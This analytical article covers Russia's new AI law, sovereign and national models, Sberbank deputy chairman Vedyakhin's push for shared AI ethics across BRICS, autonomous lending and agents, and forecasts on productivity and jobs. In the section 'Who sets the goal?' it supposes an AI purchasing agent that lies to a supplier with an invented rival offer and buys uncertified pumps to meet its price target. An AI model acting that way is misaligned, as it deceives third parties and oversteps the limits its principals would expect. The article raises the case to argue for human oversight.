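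Developers of sovereign and national models can also train them on copyrighted works without the owner's permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly available without technical barriers. Denuo assumes that this use will be free because the law does not mention payment. If so, a novelist whose publisher has put a book online would receive nothing when a developer trains a model on it. Developers still need a legal basis to use personal data, even if they find it on an open website.

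Sberbank itself may do particularly well. In June, unnamed sources told reporters that its model fitted the sovereign class and Yandex's fitted the national one, though neither model has its status yet. Firm.One (2026), another law firm, warned that state support and reserved markets could help the developers of such models become dominant and expose them to action under competition law.

According to Firm.One, the law also lets developers of sovereign and national models take part in writing ethical rules for AI, and counts this as a form of state support. Companies already had that role in practice through the Alliance, and the statute now gives it to some of them formally. The firm's summary mentions no similar role for the public.

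### What is in force now

Only the law's general organisational provisions apply so far, having taken effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on labels, copyright and notices to users, and the duties of sovereign and national developers, start on 1 March 2027, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). This may be why news reports seem to disagree. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta says the main provisions began in September, while parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, says most of them start in March.

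If the government reserves a sector for Russian models, any other model already in use there on 1 March 2027 can stay in use until September 2032, as long as its data remains in Russia. By late November the digital ministry had drafted rules for granting the two statuses, the trade site Sostav reported. Shadaev expects at least two sovereign models to register in the spring.

The law makes companies liable for breaking it, but the state has not yet set any penalties. The law also does not specify who pays when a model causes harm, because the drafters removed that part. Vedyakhin has said that fear of responsibility holds back AI agents, and clear liability rules might have reduced that fear. Experts have since published a separate draft law on the safe use of AI. It would add requirements for producers and operators, protect users and divide responsibility for a model's errors, which is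 much closer to what critics of soft law have asked for. Vedyakhin's view of that draft would show more about his position than his praise for a law that mainly supports developers.

### The AI Alliance Network and BRICS

Vedyakhin also wants common rules abroad. The Alliance recruits foreign signatories to the Code and belongs to the AI Alliance Network, which began in 2024 as a group for BRICS countries. Vedyakhin told Khaleej Times that by November 2025 the network had 17 associations from 14 countries, including some outside BRICS such as Serbia, Chile and Cuba. The Russian Alliance chaired the network's secretariat that year. Vedyakhin hoped to add associations and universities from eight Arab countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

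He said the network reached more than 7,000 partners, but did not explain what a partner does. He mostly described members doing research and sharing experience. They had held nine sessions on the future of AI and were preparing an online collection of case studies with a programme of UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency. He mentioned no ethical or legal rule that they had adopted together, so aligned norms were still a goal.

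Sberbank has a commercial reason to pursue harmonised rules. Vedyakhin called exports of Russian AI to BRICS markets "strategically imperative". Western sanctions make these markets even more important. He also said that harmonised rules would make it easier to exchange technology. If Brazil, India and Egypt each required a different safety test for a medical model, a Russian developer would have to pay for three tests.

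Vedyakhin supported China's proposal for a global open-source AI ecosystem, in which developers publish their models for others to download and change. He said this would lower barriers and strengthen the Global South. Russia also has a practical interest in the idea, because its companies often build on Chinese open models and the new law lets them do so with state support. In July 2026, Vedyakhin offered to share the Alliance's experience with Chinese companies and regulators.

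### Can sovereign models share one set of ethics?

Vedyakhin told Khaleej Times that national models such as GigaChat showed Sberbank's commitment to technological sovereignty, a country's ability to build and run important technology without relying on foreign suppliers. In the same interview he called for AI standards that protect everyone's safety and rights "regardless of geography". He did not discuss whether the two aims might conflict.

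His remarks on exports suggest that countries could share rules while developers adapt their models. He said Russian developers must adjust their products to each country's language, culture and laws, and noted that GigaChat can already answer in Arabic. This could work well for a rule such as telling customers they are talking to a machine, which means much the same in Moscow and Riyadh.

It works less well for a model's values. A sovereign Russian model has to conform to traditional Russian values, while a Saudi ministry may want one that follows Saudi law and customs. Sberbank could make a second version, but the shared ethics would then cover only the points both governments already agree on.

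Data raises a similar difficulty. If Saudi Arabia copied Russia's rule and required its own sovereign models to process data inside the country, a GigaChat service running in Moscow would not qualify. A Saudi company could get around this by downloading a published open-source model and running it in Riyadh. But it would then depend on a foreign developer to keep publishing new versions, a dependence that Russia's own rules for sovereign models do not allow.

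## What does Vedyakhin expect AI to do, and how far should it act alone?

Vedyakhin expects AI agents to plan and finish complex tasks by themselves within five to ten years. For now, he wants them to act alone where errors have minor consequences and people to stay in charge where the consequences are serious, an approach he calls controlled autonomy. But he also hopes AI will one day make the decisions and take responsibility for them where the consequences are serious too, which is hard to reconcile with the Code he promoted.

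### The book on strong AI

In 2021, the year of the Code, Vedyakhin co-wrote the book *Strong Artificial Intelligence: On the Approaches to Superintelligence*. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Smolin and Shen's *How and why to overcome the barriers between us and AGI* lists the book's authors as Burtsev, Bukhvalov, Vedyakhin "et al." The three names are in Russian alphabetical order, so their order doesn't show how much Vedyakhin wrote. Because the book has several authors, a passage from it is weak evidence of his own opinion.

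Smolin and Shen, who think AGI is feasible and necessary, cite the book for the claim that AGI has moved from science fiction to a practical goal since about 2017. Sberbank seems to have shared that goal. In *The task of creating an Artificial General Intelligence*, Dubrovsky (2021) credited the bank with the leading role in organising Russia's research programme on AGI, which he considered strategically important for the country.

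By July 2026 Vedyakhin was talking about AGI differently. According to AI Alliance Russia, he told the Chinese outlet GeekPark that current models cannot set their own goals, so the task is "not a race for AGI" but creating practical AI. The Alliance has not dropped the subject, however, and *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* (2025), the report of its AI Horizons project, has a chapter on the elements of AGI.

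Russia's lag in AI may be part of the reason. Gref said in June 2026 that Russia was six to eight months behind China, and that China was about half a year behind the United States, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report *俄工商会：到2030年AI对俄罗斯经济贡献或达GDP的5.5%* (2026). That would put Russia at least a year behind the United States. Gref did not think the gap with China was serious, but a company in a country that is behind has little to gain from calling AI a race to AGI.

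### Who sets the goal?

Vedyakhin's conclusion does not follow from his premise. A system that could do any intellectual job its owner assigned would count as strong AI, even if it did not choose its own goals.

A system can also do harm while pursuing a goal that someone gave it, so his premise is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a factory tells an AI purchasing agent to buy pumps at the lowest possible price by Friday. The agent could invent a rival offer to push the supplier's price down, or order pumps without a safety certificate because they cost less. The agent would have chosen these steps itself, and the factory might not learn about them until a pump failed.

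This matters more as agents become easier to make. Vedyakhin says almost anyone can now create one by describing the task in ordinary language, without programming. People describing a task tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, such as that the agent shouldn't lie to suppliers.

The Alliance also described Sberbank's GigaAgent as "self-developing" and said visitors to the Shanghai exhibition could watch it evolve in real time, but it did not explain what in the agent changes. If the agent only learns new skills that staff then approve, this is fairly ordinary software development, but if it rewrites its own instructions, it comes closer to the recursive self-improvement named in the title of the Code's article on strong AI.

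### Tickets, loans and patients

Vedyakhin sorts tasks by how serious a mistake would be. Booking the wrong ticket does little harm, but an agent that issues a loan is handling someone else's money by proxy, and a mistake there is many times more serious. In healthcare and complex production chains, he considers mistakes too serious for agents to act alone.

As a hypothetical example, if a wrong ticket costs 10,000 rubles and an agent makes one mistake in 100 bookings, the average loss is 100 rubles per booking. If the same agent issues loans of 100 million rubles and loses the whole sum one time in 100, the average loss is 1 million rubles per loan. To reduce the average loss to 100 rubles, the agent could make only one such mistake in a million loans. The bank would need about 3 million loans in a row without a mistake to be 95% sure that the agent was that reliable.

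A bank doesn't need a standard this strict, since its own staff make mistakes too. A fairer test is whether the agent loses less money than human loan officers do on similar loans. A bank can also spread its losses over thousands of borrowers and cover them with interest, whereas a hospital cannot make up for one patient's wrong treatment by treating the others well.

Vedyakhin wants AI agents used in critical infrastructure only after developers have collected statistics on their reliability in routine tasks. This is a sensible first step, but a good record on routine tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will handle rare situations, which are often the dangerous ones. For example, an agent that has booked a million tickets correctly may still fail to notice that a laboratory has swapped two blood samples.

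Lending statistics have two further weaknesses. They arrive late, because a three-year loan issued in December 2025 could still default in 2028. They also cover only one kind of mistake, because the bank finds out when a borrower it accepted fails to repay but rarely finds out that an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Most of the harm from a wrongful rejection falls on the applicant, so a rule based on the bank's own losses would leave out much of it.

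### The loan without a loan officer

At the end of 2025 Sberbank issued its first fully autonomous loan to a corporate client. Vedyakhin said no employee took part between the application and the decision. He called it the first such loan in Russia, according to В городе N's *В ближайшие 5–10 лет ИИ станет цифровым исполнителем сложных задач* (2026). Neither account gives the amount or names the borrower, so it is hard to judge how much the bank risked.

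Sberbank planned to move up to half of its deals with medium-sized and large companies to autonomous mode in 2026. So the bank is already automating loans, although Vedyakhin counts them among the decisions where errors are serious. In practice, he seems willing to let AI act alone on money but not on health or physical safety. That position is defensible, but it is looser than "people decide where errors are costly".

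Vedyakhin did not say who supervises such loans. Presumably some employees set limits in advance, such as the largest sum the agent may lend, and others monitor repayments afterwards. This could satisfy article 3.1 of the Code, under which logs count as supervision. The article also calls for cancelling decisions where reasonable, but a loan would have to be cancelled before the money leaves the bank.

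The bank can easily check one autonomous loan afterwards, but checking half of all deals would be much harder, and it would probably have to rely on samples. If employees reviewed a random 5% of 1,000 autonomous loans, and a fault had affected ten of the 1,000, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the ten would be in their sample.

Responsibility for the loan is clearer, at least from outside the bank, because Article 3.2 leaves it with a person or company, in this case Sberbank. Inside the bank, it is harder to assign. When a loan officer approves a bad loan, the bank knows whom to ask about it. With an agent, responsibility could fall on the team that built the model, the managers who approved its use or the people who set its limits, and each could blame the others. The bank could solve this by naming one executive responsible for its decisions before the agent starts work.

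Deals between companies may leave even less time for a person to step in. Bashinform's *Александр Ведяхин рассказал о новых возможностях ИИ для решения задач предпринимателей* (2026) describes a pilot at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum in June 2026, in which a buyer's AI agent and a supplier's AI agent completed a purchase of industrial equipment, from request to payment, in under a minute. At that speed, people can control a deal only by setting limits beforehand.

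### Fear of responsibility

Vedyakhin thinks people hold AI agents back more than technology does. "The barrier is fear of responsibility," he said in Shanghai, according to В городе N. According to the same report, laws and risk management systems that have not kept up with the technology also hold agents back. The report proposes developing controls, explainable decisions and regulation alongside AI rather than slowing AI down.

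Vedyakhin is probably right that unclear liability discourages companies. A manager who might lose their job over an agent's mistake, and gains little if the agent does well, has good reason to refuse it. But some of this fear is useful because it makes people check the agent's work, and Vedyakhin wants that kind of checking in medicine. He said healthcare accounts for about a quarter of all AI systems in Russia's regions, and that most of these support a doctor's decision. In his view, the doctor must understand the logic of a diagnosis and cannot trust the algorithm blindly.

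Technology is probably still a barrier, too. The iFeng interview, reported the same day, describes the reliability of autonomous action as the key technological frontier. If agents are not yet reliable enough to act alone, a company that refuses to let them may have judged them correctly.

Vedyakhin said the real challenge of the coming years is to move from AI that helps with a decision to AI that "makes the decision and answers for the result" in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. If he meant this literally, it contradicts article 3.2. An agent also can't pay compensation or lose a licence. He may have meant only that companies should judge agents by their results, but the difference would matter to a patient seeking compensation for a wrong diagnosis.

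In September 2026, В городе N reported Vedyakhin as saying that AI remains a support tool "for now" in healthcare and complex production, while a person makes the decisions. Together with the July remark, this suggests that he sees human control in medicine as temporary, lasting until technology and rules improve. The September report also describes controlled autonomy as the main barrier to AI, although in July he had presented it as the right way to introduce agents. The wording may be the reporter's.

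### The forecasts

Vedyakhin's main forecast is that AI will change from an interface that answers questions into a "digital executor" that carries out multi-step tasks. He expects this to happen over the next five to ten years and says it has already begun. Sberbank's agents compare suppliers' offers, negotiate and complete some purchases without employees.

He also expects agents to become a normal part of the economy, and AI to merge with energy, materials and manufacturing. As a sign of fast progress, he said the best models had more than doubled their scores in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult expert questions. But that test does not show whether an agent will handle a company's money reliably.

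Sberbank calculates that AI could add more than 11.2 trillion rubles to the Russian economy (about $137 billion at late-November 2026 rates), or over 6% of GDP. В городе N gives no method or target year, and Vedyakhin did not say which year's GDP he meant. Vladimir Padalko, a vice-president of Russia's Chamber of Commerce and Industry, gave a similar estimate of about 5.5% of GDP by 2030. For the Far East alone, Sberbank expects a combined gain of 683 billion rubles by 2030, according to CNews' *Искусственный интеллект принесет Дальнему Востоку 683 млрд рублей к 2030 году* (2026).

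The estimates of current use are much further apart. Vedyakhin said in July 2026 that, by the bank's own estimate, 20–30% of Russian companies were introducing AI. Padalko, citing various assessments, said that 60–70% were using it in their work by the end of 2025. They were probably counting different things. A firm where one accountant drafts letters with a chatbot could count as using AI in Padalko's figure but not as introducing it in Vedyakhin's.

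### Sberbank's own numbers

Vedyakhin has put autonomous AI in Russia at "a few per cent" on two different measures. In В городе N's report on AI researchers, this is the share of companies whose autonomous agents have a real economic effect. In the report on fear of responsibility, it is the share of processes in which an agent acts without human control. The two shares could differ widely, because a company could use one agent for one process out of hundreds.

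The lending figures have similar problems. According to one July report, Sberbank issues all its loans to individuals automatically, although AI helps approve only 60% of its mortgages. Mortgages are normally loans to individuals, so either the first figure excludes them or "automatically" refers to something simpler than AI.

Vedyakhin put AI-assisted corporate lending at 5 trillion rubles in July and, for large businesses, at about 8 trillion in November. This looks like rapid growth, though the categories may differ. Neither total shows how much of the money an agent lent by itself. The November report also does not show how close the bank had come to its target of half of all deals.

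In September 2026 Sberbank had more than 1,000 AI agents, which completed hundreds of tasks a day together with staff. If "hundreds" is the combined total, the average agent finishes less than one task a day. According to the same report, the agents take over up to 80% of routine work, the bank prepares reports 70% faster, and employees save up to 81.5% of their working time. The report gives no method for measuring these figures.

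The last figure is a maximum, since it is given as "up to" 81.5%. An employee who saved that much of a 40-hour week would finish the old workload in 7.4 hours and be more than five times as productive. Vedyakhin forecasts that productivity will rise by only 20–30% across the whole country, so the higher figure probably describes one very suitable task or team. The headline still says that Sberbank's staff save 80% of their time.

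### Jobs and retraining

Vedyakhin expects AI to change what people do in their jobs without abolishing their professions. At the St Petersburg forum, he presented a study by Sberbank and the Labour Ministry, according to Pravda Severa's *Искусственный интеллект меняет не саму профессию, а навыки внутри неё* (2026). The researchers used AI to analyse 22 million job advertisements from 2022 to 2026. They identified 13,500 skills, sorted them into 435 occupational groups and concluded that AI will affect 60–70% of the skills in each profession.

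This large dataset is a useful guide to what employers ask for. But an advertisement describes the worker an employer hopes to find, which may not match the work people in the job do. "Affect" is also a broad word, since AI affects a translator's skills whether it checks the spelling or translates the whole text.

Vedyakhin said productivity in Russia could rise by 20–30% and the need for workers could fall by 10–22%. He did not say how the two ranges relate. If both figures are at the low end, the country would produce 8% more with 10% fewer workers (1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08). If both are at the high end, it would produce about 1% more with 22% fewer workers (1.30 × 0.78 = 1.014). In both cases, the workforce would shrink by a larger percentage than output would grow. Job losses would be smaller if "need" includes vacancies that employers cannot fill now.

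Izvestia's *Голикова назвала главной задачей научить сотрудников использовать ИИ-технологии* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova gave almost the same productivity range at the same session, 21–33% by 2032. Her figure covers robots as well as generative AI. It may come partly from the same research, since the Labour Ministry was Sberbank's partner, so it is not much of an independent check.

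Kommersant reported in June that the government sees AI partly as a remedy for a worker shortage it expects to last until 2032, though the discussion at the forum also covered the risks to workers. Kommersant also reported that, at another session, managers from Sberbank, VK and the classified-ads site Avito argued that AI would not replace people because there are too few workers.

The shortage makes mass unemployment less likely, but the people who lose work may not be able to do the vacant jobs. A 55-year-old bank clerk in Volgograd may be unwilling or unable to become a welder in Khabarovsk.

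Vedyakhin proposes retraining, saying that AI has made learning much faster and that a year and a half is now enough to master a new profession. He did not say who would pay workers' wages during that time. His study looks at which skills will change over the next 12 to 18 months, so a job could change again before someone finishes retraining for it. Learning one new skill within an existing job should take less time, and the study could show workers which skill to learn first.
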